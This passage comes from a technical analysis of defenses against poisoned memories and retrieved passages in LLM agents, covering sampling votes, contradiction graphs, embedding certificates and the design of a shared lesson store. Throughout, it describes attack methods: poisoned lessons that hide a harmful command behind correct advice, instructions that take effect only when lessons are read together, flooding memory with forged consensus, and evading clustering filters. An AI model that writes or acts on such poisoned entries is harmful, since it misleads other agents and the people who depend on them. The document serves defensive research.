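| 2 | 44.7% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 68.4% | 71.2% |

Adding more samples to the vote helps only while fewer than half of them contain a poisoned entry. With three poisoned entries in the store, most samples contain at least one, so adding samples makes a malicious majority more likely.

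A longer list lowers the bound. With five runs and samples of five entries, the list needs at least 21 entries to keep the bound at or below 10% if one entry is poisoned, 39 if two are and 57 if three are. The formula gives 9.5% for five poisoned entries in a list of 95, which contradicts Sharma's statement that with five or more the bound stays near 100% whatever the length of the list.

Finding that many useful entries is harder. Suppose the failed migration has only four useful lessons, however long the list is. Suppose also that the model answers correctly if a sample contains at least one of them, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". A clean list of 20 then produces a correct majority 86% of the time, but this falls to 18% with a clean list of 57. The longer list is safer mainly because the agent usually gets no answer.

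The 10.4% is a probability over the system's own random draws, so the risk recurs each time an agent asks. If ten agents hit the same failure and one poisoned lesson is on the list, the chance that at least one receives the malicious answer could be as high as 66%. By contrast, a certificate from RobustRAG's vote rules out a changed answer on that query, provided the attacker stays within the budget. This difference matters more than the small δ suggests when an action destroys data.

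### Fifteen invented company policies

Sharma tested the defense on 15 questions about the policies of a fictional company, such as how large an expense needs the finance chief's approval and how soon the company must report a data breach. For each question, the attacker, acting as a legitimate user, planted a plausible policy update containing the false answer chosen for that question. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both the agent and the judge. Sharma ran each question 30 times, for a total of 450 trials per setting.

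| Honest entries in the store | Poisoned entries | Bound | Attack success, identical copies | Attack success, reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | not tested |
| 10 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 96.2% |

The bounds for the smaller store are much higher because its retrieved lists had only 11 to 13 entries, which made samples of five more likely to include a poisoned one. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 14 of the 15 questions in a single pass over this store.

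The headline figure of 8.0% has a 95% interval of 5.8% to 10.9%. The figure was also 8.0% when a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the agent. In another test, the attacker could only send queries, and the agent itself wrote and signed the poisoned entry. Over 150 trials, SMSR cut the success rate of this attack from 65.3% to 5.3%.

All three rates for reworded copies are slightly above the bound. Chance could explain each gap, but a flaw in the proof's account of the vote, described below, could also contribute. In the test with one poisoned entry and ten honest ones, five of the 15 questions exceeded 41.5%. Sharma treats this as expected for a tight bound, but a valid worst-case bound has to hold for every question. A better defense of the result is that, with only 30 trials per question, the measured rates can differ a lot from the true rates by chance.

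On clean queries, accuracy was 85% with the full defense and 90% without it. The 80 clean trials were split across four configurations. If each had 20, the difference is one answer, so the experiment can't show whether sampling reduces accuracy. The preprint also doesn't report how often the defended agent answered correctly while under attack.

A simpler defense with no certificate generates one answer with the retrieved memories and another without them, and uses the second if the two disagree. In the store with 20 honest entries, the attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials, compared with 8.0% for SMSR. Sharma calls these rates comparable because their 95% intervals overlap, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference. If the trials were independent, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance.

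The simpler defense may still be a poor fit for lessons. A model knows nothing about a fictional company's policies, so its answer without memory will disagree with honest entries as well as poisoned ones. This problem would show up in accuracy on clean queries, which the comparison doesn't include. The baseline is also only loosely based on A-MemGuard, which compares the reasoning that different retrieved memories lead to, as *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) explains.

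### How a consistent minority wins

The experiment on counting methods is also useful to developers who don't sample. Sharma took five answers to each of 15 questions from a single pass and counted them in two ways. The attack succeeded on 14 questions (93.3%) when identical strings counted as votes for the same answer, and on two (13.3%) when the judge's labels were the votes.

Suppose two of the five samples contain the poisoned policy, and the model answers "The limit is $50,000" for both. The other three lack the relevant honest entry, and for these the model gives three differently worded versions of "I don't know." If votes are counted by exact string, the attacker's answer wins with two votes, because the other three answers get one each. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect. If the judge's labels are counted instead, all three fall under "neither", which wins three to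 two.

These figures come from a single pass and overstate the benefit. The sampling formula gives a better estimate of the effect. With one poisoned entry in a list of 11, at least two of the five samples are contaminated 75% of the time, and at least three 41.5% of the time. If contaminated runs always repeat the same string and clean runs never match, two contaminated runs are enough to win a string count, but it takes three to win a label count that requires a majority.

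In the example, counting labels prevents the false answer but doesn't give the agent the right one. Because "neither" can win the vote in SMSR, many irrelevant lessons can also outvote a few useful ones.

### A judge that needs to know the answer

The judge's labels are the weakest part of the design. In the experiments, every question comes with its correct answer and the attacker's false one, so a judge can tell "correct" from "malicious" by comparison. A live agent has neither answer to compare against. If a judge did know the correct answer, the system could return the first answer it approved, and the vote would be unnecessary.

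Among the limitations, Sharma discusses an attacker who learns to write text that the judge approves, and suggests changing the judge model and its instructions from time to time. This addresses only attempts to fool the judge. The preprint does not explain how a live judge would know which answers are correct. In the preprint's check on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with Haiku on 97.6% of 84 answers. This shows that the two models apply the labels alike, but not that either could apply them without a reference answer.

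An attacker could also exceed the bound by fooling the judge. Suppose a poisoned lesson gives the correct advice to roll back and adds a harmful command to run afterward. If the judge fails to detect the command, all five answers count as correct and the system returns the first. That answer comes from a contaminated sample 25% of the time, above the 10.4% the bound allows. The system can prevent this by returning only an option from a fixed list, because then no text from the attacker reaches the agent.

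A fixed list also removes the need for a judge who knows the truth. For the failed migration, the program only needs to record whether each run's answer was to roll back (A), force the migration through (B) or abstain. But the proof can no longer rest on the assumption that clean samples never produce the attacker's answer, because honest lessons may be wrong and the model may misread them. If 10% of clean samples produce B, the chance that any one run produces B rises from 25% to as much as 32.5%, and the chance of a majority for B rises from 10.4% to as much as 19.8%.

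### Three labels and a missing majority

SMSR returns the label with the most votes, but the proof covers only cases where malicious answers are at least half of the total. This includes every successful attack when there are two labels and an odd number of runs, but with three labels a malicious label can win with less than half of the votes.

If three of seven runs return the malicious label, two return the correct label and two return neither, the malicious label wins with less than half of the votes. With one poisoned entry among 20, the chance that at least three of seven samples are contaminated is 24.4%, compared with the published bound of 7.1%. An attacker can reach 24.4% only if the clean answers split evenly every time, which is unlikely, but a certificate has to allow for it.

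Five runs leave a smaller gap, because two malicious votes can tie but can't win outright. With two malicious votes, two correct and one neither, the result depends on how the program breaks the tie, which Sharma's algorithm does not specify. If ties can go to the malicious label, two contaminated samples may be enough, and the chance of at least two is 36.7%. This might explain part of the excess for reworded copies, but the results don't include the vote counts needed to check.

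A simple fix is to return an answer only if more than half of all runs support it, and otherwise stop or ask a person. The published bound then holds, as long as clean samples don't produce malicious answers and the judge labels every answer correctly. However, the agent will more often get no answer.

### Proving that the right answer wins

Even with a majority rule, the bound covers only malicious answers. A system that always replied "I don't know" would have an attack success rate of zero without answering any questions. Under RobustRAG's definition of a certificate, a missing or wrong answer scores zero, so SMSR's δ is not comparable with certified accuracy.

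The method that SMSR adapts does certify the answer itself. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classified an image many times while showing the classifier only a few randomly chosen pixels each time. They proved that an attacker who changes ρ of an image's d pixels can shift any label's share of the votes by at most

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

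where k is the number of pixels shown and the share is over all possible samples. This is SMSR's formula for q, with pixels in place of entries. Levine and Feizi then took a step that SMSR omits. They certified a label only if its share on the original image exceeded one half by more than Δ, so that it would keep a majority after any such attack. On handwritten digits, showing 45 of 784 pixels at a time, they could certify more than half of the images against changes to any eight pixels.

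The same condition applies to 20 lessons sampled five at a time. More than 75% of all possible samples must lead to rolling back for that answer to be certified against one poisoned lesson. The threshold rises to 94.7% for two poisoned lessons and to 110% for three, so no answer can be certified against three. The formula is the same if the clean and poisoned lists are swapped, so an agent can also start from a list that may already be poisoned and show that the clean list would have produced the same majority.

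Five runs are too few for this test. A developer has to use a small number of the 15,504 possible samples to estimate the share of all samples that favors A. Five unanimous runs show with 95% confidence only that the share is above 55%. Showing that it is above 75% takes 11 unanimous runs, and showing that it is above 94.7% takes 56.

The certificate applies to the answer that would win over all possible samples, and a vote over only a few samples may produce a different one. Levine and Feizi therefore choose the answer with a separate statistical test, which abstains when the leading labels' vote counts are too close.

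### Random samples or disjoint groups

Sampling adds little when a single lesson is enough to answer. Reading the 20 retrieved lessons one at a time and taking a vote withstands nine poisoned lessons if all the honest ones support A. With nine poisoned lessons, SMSR's bound is above 99.9%.

The advantage remains when useful lessons are scarce. If the four useful lessons rank 1, 2, 5 and 8 and the system retrieves 20 lessons, three injected lessons push out only irrelevant ones. If the model abstains on every irrelevant lesson, A wins by four votes to three. SMSR's bound for three poisoned entries is 68.4%.

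When the model needs several lessons at once, disjoint groups are the better comparison. The table assumes 20 retrieved lessons and a right answer from every group without a poisoned lesson.

| Design | Lessons per answer | Answering calls | Poisoned lessons it is certain to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random samples (SMSR) | 5 | 5, plus 5 for the judge | 0 |
| Four disjoint groups | 5 | 4 | 1 |
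| Ten disjoint groups | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Twenty single lessons | 1 | 20 | 9 |

One poisoned lesson can contaminate several random samples but only one disjoint group. Four groups of five therefore eliminate the risk of up to 10.4% that five random samples leave, and they use fewer calls. SMSR makes ten calls, counting the judge. Ten groups of two use the same number and withstand four poisoned lessons, provided that two lessons are enough to produce an answer.

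Sampling has an advantage when the attacker plants more poisoned lessons than the groups can tolerate. Two poisoned lessons in different groups can force a tie among four groups every time, but they produce a malicious majority among five random samples in at most 40.2% of cases. A developer can also add samples without making each one smaller, whereas adding groups leaves fewer lessons in each.

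Random samples do not solve the problem of two lessons that the model must read together, such as the pair about the saved checkpoint. If each sample draws five of 20 lessons, only 5.3% of samples contain a given pair. Sampling works better when many lessons are interchangeable. If 12 of the 20 concern the failure and the model needs any two of them, 94% of samples contain at least two.

Smaller samples are much safer if the model can use them. With three poisoned lessons among 20, samples of two reduce the bound for five runs from 68.4% to 14.3%. Shen and colleagues' sampling variant of ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two from 50 documents, favoring higher-ranked documents. With their weights, a poisoned document at the top rank appears in about 19% of samples, compared with 4% if all documents were equally likely. This weighting suits web search better than a lesson store, where a poisoned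 lesson can easily rank first. Tan and colleagues also use combinations of passages, but they combine vectors instead of counting votes.

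## Selecting passages by how well they agree

Voting, partitioning and sampling all keep passages in separate prompts and combine only the answers. Another family of defenses compares the retrieved passages, drops those that don't fit with the rest, and gives the model the remaining ones in a single prompt. This keeps detail that a vote or a keyword list throws away, and lets the model connect facts from different passages. But the proofs for these defenses cover the choice of passages, or a vector computed from them, and not the final answer, which a vote's certificate does cover.

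### The largest set without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, starts by generating an answer from each passage separately, as RobustRAG does. It drops every passage that leads to "I don't know". A smaller model then estimates the probability that each pair of remaining answers is contradictory. The system treats the passages as points in a graph and joins two of them with an edge if that probability is at least 50%.

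Next, the system looks for the largest set of passages with no edge between any two of them, known as a maximum independent set. If several sets tie for largest, it compares their highest-ranked passages, then their second-highest, and so on, and picks the set with the higher-ranked passage at the first difference. The model then answers the query from the passages in that set. The search can take exponential time, but 20 passages have only about a million subsets, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds.

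Suppose an agent with a failed migration retrieves six lessons that each lead to an answer. Lessons 1, 3, 4 and 6 are honest and favor rolling back, while lessons 2 and 5 are poisoned and favor forcing the migration through. The result depends on what the contradiction detector gets wrong:

| Detector's errors | Largest sets without contradictions | Set chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | {1, 3, 4, 6} | {1, 3, 4, 6} |
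| It marks 4 and 6 as contradictory | {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 6} | {1, 3, 4} |
| It also misses the contradictions between 2 and 1 and between 2 and 3 | {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 6} | {1, 2, 3} |

In the last row, the poisoned lesson gets in because it ranks second. If it had ranked last, the tie would have gone to an honest set. Favoring high ranks therefore helps the attacker in a lesson store, where a poisoned lesson can easily rank near the top.

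When the agent only has to choose between A and B, it doesn't need the detector, because two answers contradict each other exactly when they name different options. The largest set without contradictions is then all the lessons that favor the more popular option, so selecting it amounts to a majority vote. Having the model then reread those lessons in full only adds risk, because a lesson that favors A when read alone may also contain other instructions.

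Shen and colleagues suggest that a developer could follow the selection with a robust way of combining answers. But if the developer uses a vote, its margin doesn't reliably show how many poisoned lessons the result can withstand. If six lessons favor A and four favor B, the selection removes the four, and the vote becomes 6 to 0. Under the live rule, this margin of 6 appears to withstand two poisoned lessons, but the true margin of 2 doesn't withstand one.

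### What the detector has to get right

If the detector never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the k passages are poisoned, ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the honest ones. The honest passages all agree, so they form a set of more than k/2. A set that contains a poisoned passage can't contain any honest ones, so it has at most k′ members, fewer than the honest set.

The main theorem allows for errors. Let h = k − k′ be the number of honest passages. Let ε₁ be the highest chance that the detector marks two honest answers as contradictory, and ε₂ the highest chance that it misses a contradiction between an honest answer and a poisoned one. The theorem requires k′ ≤ k/5 and

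ε₁ < μ/h and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)h − 1) / ((1 + δ)eh)

where e ≈ 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. When k is large enough, the chance that a poisoned passage gets into the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as k grows. Neither theorem uses the ranks, which only settle ties.

For ten passages, two of them poisoned, setting μ to ¼ requires ε₁ below 3.1% and ε₂ below about 23%. The limit on ε₁ becomes stricter as the list grows, because more honest pairs create more chances for a false alarm. Shen and colleagues' detector was right on about 91% of an ordinary test set and 70.2% of a deliberately difficult one. These tests have three possible labels and use different kinds of text, so their error rates can't be inserted into the formula, and they don't show that the detector meets these limits. A developer would have to measure ε₁ and ε₂ on isolated answers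 from the store.

The theorem also gives no useful figure for short lists. The selection can fail if too many false alarms break up the honest set, and the proof shows that the chance of this is at most exp(−μ(h − 1)/6). Even with μ close to ½, this limit is 56% for ten passages with two poisoned, and 29% for 20 with four. Simulations give a better idea of the risk. Shen and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs for each setting, with ε₁ at 5% and ε₂ at 20% or 40%. The chance of selecting a poisoned passage stayed near zero up to about three poisoned passages out of ten and seven out of 20.

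Both the proof and the simulations assume that the detector's errors are independent, which is doubtful when honest answers resemble each other. Suppose eight honest lessons all lead to the answer "roll back", and the detector misses a contradiction 20% of the time. If its errors are independent, a poisoned lesson passes all eight comparisons about three times in a million. But if the eight answers are nearly identical, the detector makes the same comparison eight times, and the poisoned lesson could pass 20% of the time. Attackers can exploit these repeated errors because, as Shen and colleagues observe, the detector rarely marks "A or B" as contradicting "A".

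The theorems count only passages that produce an answer. In the datasets used for testing, only 19% to 31% of passages contained the correct answer word for word. If three honest passages out of ten produce an answer, a single poisoned one makes up a quarter of the passages counted, which is more than the main theorem allows.

### Weighted samples for long lists

For long lists of passages, Shen and colleagues' sampling variant draws 20 samples of two passages each, weighted by rank, and generates an answer from each sample. It then searches for the largest set of samples whose answers don't contradict each other.

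The guarantee depends on η, the total weight of the poisoned passages, where a passage's weight is its chance of being picked on each draw. A sample of two contains no poison with probability (1 − η)². For 20 samples, the chance that at least half are clean is at least

1 − exp(−40((1 − η)² − ½)²)

as long as (1 − η)² is more than ½. Each rank has 90% of the weight of the rank above it, which makes the guarantee depend heavily on where the poisoned passages rank:

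| Poisoned passages among 50 | Total weight | Chance that a sample is clean | Guaranteed chance that at least half are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the top | 10.1% | 80.9% | 97.8% |
| 2 at the top | 19.1% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| 3 at the top | 27.2% | 52.9% | 3.4% |
| 4 at the top | 34.6% | 42.8% | none |
| 20 at the bottom | 3.7% | 92.7% | 99.9% |

In a worked example with η = 0.1, Shen and colleagues report a 97.86% chance of a robust answer, but that figure holds only with a perfect detector. Their theorem for an imperfect detector tolerates poison in at most a fifth of the samples. With 20 samples and η = 0.1, the chance of staying within that limit is about 67%.

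Mixed samples are a problem even for a perfect detector. If a sample pairs a poisoned passage with an honest one and the model gives the honest answer, there is no contradiction to detect. The sample can then survive and carry the poisoned passage into the final prompt. This may help explain why, on RealtimeQA, a poisoned passage ranked first reached the final prompt on 61.4% of queries.

That share rose to 72.4% when the injected instruction was to answer "A or B" instead of B. Accuracy did not fall, because the final model usually chose the correct answer from the two. This result gives little reason to think a lesson store would be safe, because an attacker who wants an agent to run an extra command after a correct rollback does not need to contradict the honest lessons.

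### What ReliabilityRAG costs and saves

In tests with ten retrieved passages and one injected instruction, searching for contradictions among single passages barely reduced clean accuracy. The figures for Natural Questions are percentages, and those for biographies are scores out of 100.

| Task | Model | Clean, undefended | Clean, ReliabilityRAG | Attacked at rank 1 | Attacked at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
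| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 56.2 | 60 | 54.8 | 58 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 58.4 | 60.2 | 57 | 59 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 66.6 | 66 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Biographies | Mistral-7B | 72.9 | 73.5 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| Biographies | Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6 | 73 | 71 | 72.1 |
| Biographies | GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG's advantage over RobustRAG's keyword version is clearest on the biographies, where the keyword version lowered the clean scores by about 14 to 20 points. ReliabilityRAG was also fast. With ten passages, Mistral-7B took 0.61 seconds per query with ReliabilityRAG and 0.17 seconds without a defense. Most of the extra time was spent generating the isolated answers.

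Only part of the protection comes from detecting contradictions. In a test on RealtimeQA, Shen and colleagues reversed each of the detector's decisions with 50% probability, which made the graph random. Accuracy with Mistral under attack was still 51% to 55%, compared with 12% to 49% for the undefended system and 60% to 68% with the detector working normally. A random graph leaves a small set of passages, which will often exclude the poisoned one.

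The sampling variant worked better when the poisoned passage ranked low. On RealtimeQA with Mistral, the attack success rate fell from about 22% with the poisoned passage at rank 1 to about 1% at rank 50. At rank 1, fewer attacks succeeded against RobustRAG than against the sampling variant.

### A bound on an embedding

PRA-RAG (Tan et al., Findings of ACL 2026) blends passages instead of comparing answers. By default, it retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible subsets of three. It joins the embeddings of each subset's three passages (the vectors that represent their meaning) end to end into one long vector. It then looks for the subset whose vector is closest to the majority, which is the one that needs the smallest angle around it to take in more than half of all the subsets' vectors.

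Finally, PRA-RAG averages the three embeddings in the chosen subset, giving more weight to passages that resemble the query, and passes this average to the model in place of text. For models that accept only text, Llama-3-8B turns the average back into words.

The certificate limits how far an attack can turn the chosen subset's vector. One poisoned passage among eight appears in 21 of the 56 subsets, leaving 35 clean. PRA-RAG measures R̂, the angle around the chosen vector that takes in 50 subsets. Even if those 50 include all 21 contaminated subsets, the other 29 are clean, which is more than half of the 56. The vectors chosen before and after the attack each have a majority of the subsets nearby, so at least one subset is close to both. From this, Tan and colleagues derive a maximum shift of 3R̂. The maximum would be twice the radius if the system could find the best center exactly.

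The argument needs clean subsets to be in the majority:

C(K − k′, n) > ½ C(K, n)

where K is the number of retrieved passages and n the size of each subset. With two poisoned passages among eight, only 20 of the 56 subsets are clean, and the certificate no longer applies. The default setting of "20% poisoned" satisfies the condition only because 20% of eight is 1.6, which the experiments round down to one. The main results are therefore for one poisoned passage in eight, or 12.5%. In a further test with 20 passages, 20% means four poisoned ones. Only 560 of the 1,140 subsets of three are then clean, so the maximum shifts reported for that test have no proof behind them.

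Tan and colleagues certify a limit on how much an embedding can change, but this does not limit how much the answer can change. The advice "roll back before retrying" and its opposite, "do not roll back before retrying", share nearly all their words and may have very similar embeddings. To certify an answer, Tan and colleagues would have to prove that the model gives the same answer for every vector within the certified angle, and they don't attempt this. Their theorem also applies to the long vector of the chosen subset, not the average that the model receives.

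The certified angles are also large. Under the *PoisonedRAG* attack on Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians (70 degrees) for Mistral-7B and 1.74 radians (100 degrees) for Vicuna-7B. Two vectors at 90 degrees have no similarity by this measure, so an attack could completely replace the original meaning and still be within the limit for Vicuna.

The limit doesn't predict which model resists attacks better, although Tan and colleagues recommend it as an indicator of robustness. On HotpotQA, Vicuna had a limit of 1.87 radians and an attack success rate of zero, while GPT-5-mini had a limit of 1.04 radians and an attack success rate of 9%. Each model has its own embedding space, so a developer can't directly compare angles from different models.

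For longer lists, PRA-RAG saves time by examining 200 random subsets. Tan and colleagues prove that the radius estimated this way is probably no larger than the true one, but a certificate needs a guarantee that the estimate isn't too small. They acknowledge that uniform sampling alone can't provide this guarantee, and rely instead on experiments in which the two results were usually within 3% of each other.

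The blending suppressed attacks well but lost some correct answers. With Mistral, one poisoned passage succeeded on 1% to 3% of questions, compared with 18% to 48% without a defense. But on HotpotQA, accuracy under attack was only 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG in the same evaluation.

### Consensus in a separate model

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) looks for agreement in the internal state of a separate encoder. The encoder reads the query alone and then with each passage, and the system records the change each passage makes to the encoder's final layer. From each change it subtracts the average change over all the passages, to remove the effect of their shared topic. Passages that support the same claim should leave similar remainders.

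The system then finds the remainders' geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of the remainders can't move this point arbitrarily far, as they could an ordinary average. The system scores each passage by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbors. It keeps at most half of the passages (five out of ten), and the model answers from those.

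"Certifiable" here refers to a theorem that all the surviving passages are honest if fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the honest remainders lie close together, and every poisoned remainder is far enough from every honest one. An agent can't check the last two conditions for a live query without knowing which passages are honest. Quan and colleagues say they don't claim that every false passage will have a remainder this far from the honest ones. Their theorem describes when the filter works, but it doesn't certify any particular answer or list of passages.

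The conditions are also stricter than they look. Because the system subtracts the average, the remainders always add up to zero. If no passage is poisoned, the honest remainders therefore average zero. The theorem requires their average to be some distance from zero, so it never applies to a clean list. If one passage in ten is poisoned, the same arithmetic shows that the theorem applies only when that passage's distance from the center of the honest group is more than 12.5 times the largest distance between any two honest passages.

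The experiments confirm that an honest majority isn't enough. With one poisoned passage among ten, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions, compared with 32% to 61% without a defense. With about four poisoned passages, the attacker's answers began to outnumber the correct ones, although six honest passages remained.

Mistral-7B lost at most 5 points of clean accuracy, but Llama-3.1-8B lost between 7 and 15. Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the whole procedure but had no access to the encoder. These attackers did somewhat better, with success rates of up to 11% on HotpotQA. The default encoder is publicly available, so an attacker who guesses that a store uses it could test poisoned lessons against it in advance. Quan and colleagues leave defending against attackers with encoder access as an open problem.

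### When agreement looks suspicious

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a defense without a certificate, removes passages that agree too closely instead of favoring passages that agree. It relies on the observation that poisoned passages written for the same query tend to have very similar embeddings. The system retrieves ten passages instead of five, deletes near-duplicates and sorts the rest into clusters. Among clusters of at least three passages, it removes the one that scores highest for size, compactness and relevance to the query.

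GuardRAG works well against the attacks it was designed for. With five poisoned passages among ten and GPT-4o answering, the attack succeeded on 0% to 8% of questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 37% to 46% for ReliabilityRAG and 30% to 37% for RobustRAG. Neither of those two defenses can guarantee protection when half the passages are poisoned. GuardRAG still works because it looks for signs of copying instead of following the majority. However, an attacker can hide those signs. When Jiao and colleagues let the attacker use feedback from the defense to select more varied passages, the success rate rose to 23%.

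Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that when the system retrieves only a few poisoned passages, they may not form a recognizable pattern. Two poisoned lessons can't form a cluster of three by themselves, so they stay in the prompt unless the system groups them with other lessons.

The second weakness is that honest passages can look coordinated because they agree. When paraphrases of correct passages were added to a clean list, GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 passages per query as a suspicious cluster, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In a lesson store, several agents may well hit the same failure and record the same solution in similar words. GuardRAG could then mistake their entries for coordinated ones and remove the best-supported advice.

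### Reading the survivors together

A shared prompt should help most with questions that need several passages, and Quan and colleagues' clean results fit this. On HotpotQA, which was built for such questions, RAGSentinel was 6 to 14 points more accurate than RobustRAG, depending on the model. On MS-MARCO it was 2 to 7 points less accurate. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so the contrast between the datasets is more informative than the exact gaps.

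But selecting for agreement favors passages that repeat each other, so it can also remove evidence when a question requires the model to combine different passages. For example, the lesson that explains how to look for a saved checkpoint isn't enough by itself to decide whether to roll back. ReliabilityRAG would probably drop it before looking for contradictions, because the model would answer "I don't know" from that lesson alone. RAGSentinel might drop it as an outlier, since it covers something that the other lessons don't.

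A poisoned passage that survives selection can do more damage than one that reaches a vote, because it is back in the same prompt as the honest passages. PRA-RAG's results suggest how much this matters. When Tan and colleagues gave Mistral the text of the three selected passages instead of their averaged embedding, the attack success rate rose from 1–3% to 4–11%.

An attacker can also exploit the difference between the prompts in ReliabilityRAG. The system checks each lesson by the answer it produces on its own, but the final prompt contains the full text of several lessons. A poisoned lesson could recommend rolling back and add that the agent should force the migration through whenever several lessons appear together. On its own, the lesson would produce an answer that agrees with those from every honest lesson, so it would pass the check. The harmful instruction would take effect only in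 the final prompt, after which the system does no further checks.

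## Designing and testing a defense for a shared lesson store

Most of the evidence on certified defenses comes from factual questions and image labels. To build one for a lesson store, a developer has to settle six things, roughly in this order:

1. which unit to isolate: a lesson, a session or a contributor
2. which actions the agents can choose from
3. how many lessons the model reads at once
4. what an agent does when no action wins
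5. what agents may write back to the store
6. how to test the result

Lessons differ from encyclopedia facts in ways that limit what any of these choices can achieve, so those differences come first.

### Rare lessons and lessons that hold only sometimes

Thousands of web pages may state the same fact, but a lesson may exist only once. Suppose u useful lessons all favor rolling the failed migration back (A), no honest lesson favors forcing it through (B), and injected lessons push only irrelevant ones off the retrieved list. A then wins the vote as long as the attacker adds at most u − 1 lessons for B. Five useful lessons tolerate four injected ones, two tolerate one, and a single lesson tolerates none.

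The following shares are invented, but they show how much this matters:

| Useful lessons for the task | Share of tasks (invented) | Most bad votes tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 35% | 1 to 3 |
| 5 or more | 40% | 4 or more |

Voting could certify at most 75% of tasks in this store against one bad entry, and at most 40% against four. The actual figures would be lower because the model will sometimes abstain on a useful lesson or misread it.

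The live rule, which requires a margin of more than 2t, gives an agent even less than u − 1, because the agent doesn't know how the displaced lessons would have voted. It can find out by retrieving t extra lessons. If the store holds at most t poisoned entries, the top k + t results must include all k lessons that the clean list would have contained. Let a be the number of votes for A among the top k, and b the number for its strongest rival among all k + t. At most t of the votes for A are poisoned, so on the clean list A has at least a − t votes and no rival has more than b. The answer therefore matches the clean one if

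a − b > t

With four useful lessons and only irrelevant ones ranked below them, this certifies A against three poisoned lessons, while the live rule certifies it against only one. It takes t extra model calls. The argument holds only if each prompt contains one lesson and the retriever scores each lesson independently of the others.

Adding honest lessons on a topic also helps in practice. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent whose users share one memory. With an empty memory and GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time, but this fell to 6.67% when the memory already held six honest records, two of them about the targeted patient. They tested only one pair of patients, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other stores.

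Many lessons are also true only under certain conditions. Suppose five lessons about one database system favor A, three about another favor B, and all eight are correct. The vote is 5 to 3, so the live rule certifies nothing. If the program first removes lessons about the wrong system, the vote is 5 to 0 and tolerates two poisoned lessons. The system's name and version should come from the running database, not from the agent's reading of the lessons. The filter should judge each lesson separately, so that a poisoned lesson can misstate only its own scope.

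An attacker can exploit these conditions without writing anything false. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,016 test cases in which an attacker influences how an agent forms its memories. In some, every record is authentic and describes a success, but the surrounding context makes a local rule look like a general one. All six models tested were vulnerable to some degree. A budget that counts only false lessons would miss this attack, so the budget should count any lesson whose selection or context the attacker controls.

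### Choosing the unit to isolate

A certificate counts whatever units the system keeps apart. Suppose the store holds 20 lessons about a migration failure, written in ten sessions (single runs of an agent) by five teams. The system searches each unit separately and gives it one vote, and the live rule then gives these invented results:

| Unit with one vote | Votes for A | Votes for B | Margin | Poisoned units tolerated |
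|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 16 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Session | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Team | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Isolating by lesson may give less protection than isolating by team. If one compromised team adds six lessons in six sessions, it exceeds the budgets for lessons and sessions but still counts as only one team. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that works this way, flooding the memory with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus.

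The right unit to isolate by is usually the smallest one that an attacker can't easily create. If a person reviews every lesson, that unit may be the lesson. Sessions suit a fleet where one misleading document can spoil everything an agent learns in a run, provided outsiders can't start runs at will. Otherwise, the developer should isolate by team or customer and accept fewer votes.

Isolating by team fails if several honest teams read the same malicious web page, because each may then write its own poisoned lesson. This is a realistic risk, since in *MemPoison*, poison that arrived through tool outputs or other agents' messages changed behavior more often than poison in a user's own messages. One remedy is to put all lessons based on outside text into a single partition. This limits them to one vote, but many good lessons then share that vote.

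Coordinated writing also leaves traces in metadata. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das use these traces to detect such attacks at retrieval, and they criticize earlier defenses for lacking a bound on false alarms. Such a bound protects honest contributors, but it doesn't limit how many poisoned lessons get through, so it can't replace a quota.

### Reserving places by trust instead of lowering scores

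A developer may want to favor lessons from trusted teams by adding a trust term to the retrieval score. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, a memory system made by Karunanidhi's own company. Apart from some smaller terms, the score was

w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

where trust was 0.7 for internal memories and 0 for untrusted ones. With the default weights (w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15), trust could make up for a similarity gap of at most 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories copied the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. Poisoning 1.2% of the memory cut accuracy from 85% to 30%, and the default trust term raised it only to 31.7%.

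With a larger trust weight (w_s = 0.45 and w_t = 0.35), accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But Karunanidhi then removed the poison and labeled the genuine evidence as untrusted. Without the trust term, retrieval found evidence for 99.2% of the 120 questions and accuracy was 85.8%. With the trust term, retrieval found no evidence for any question and accuracy fell to 4.2%. In a lesson store, retrieval could likewise miss the only lesson about a rare failure because a new team wrote it.

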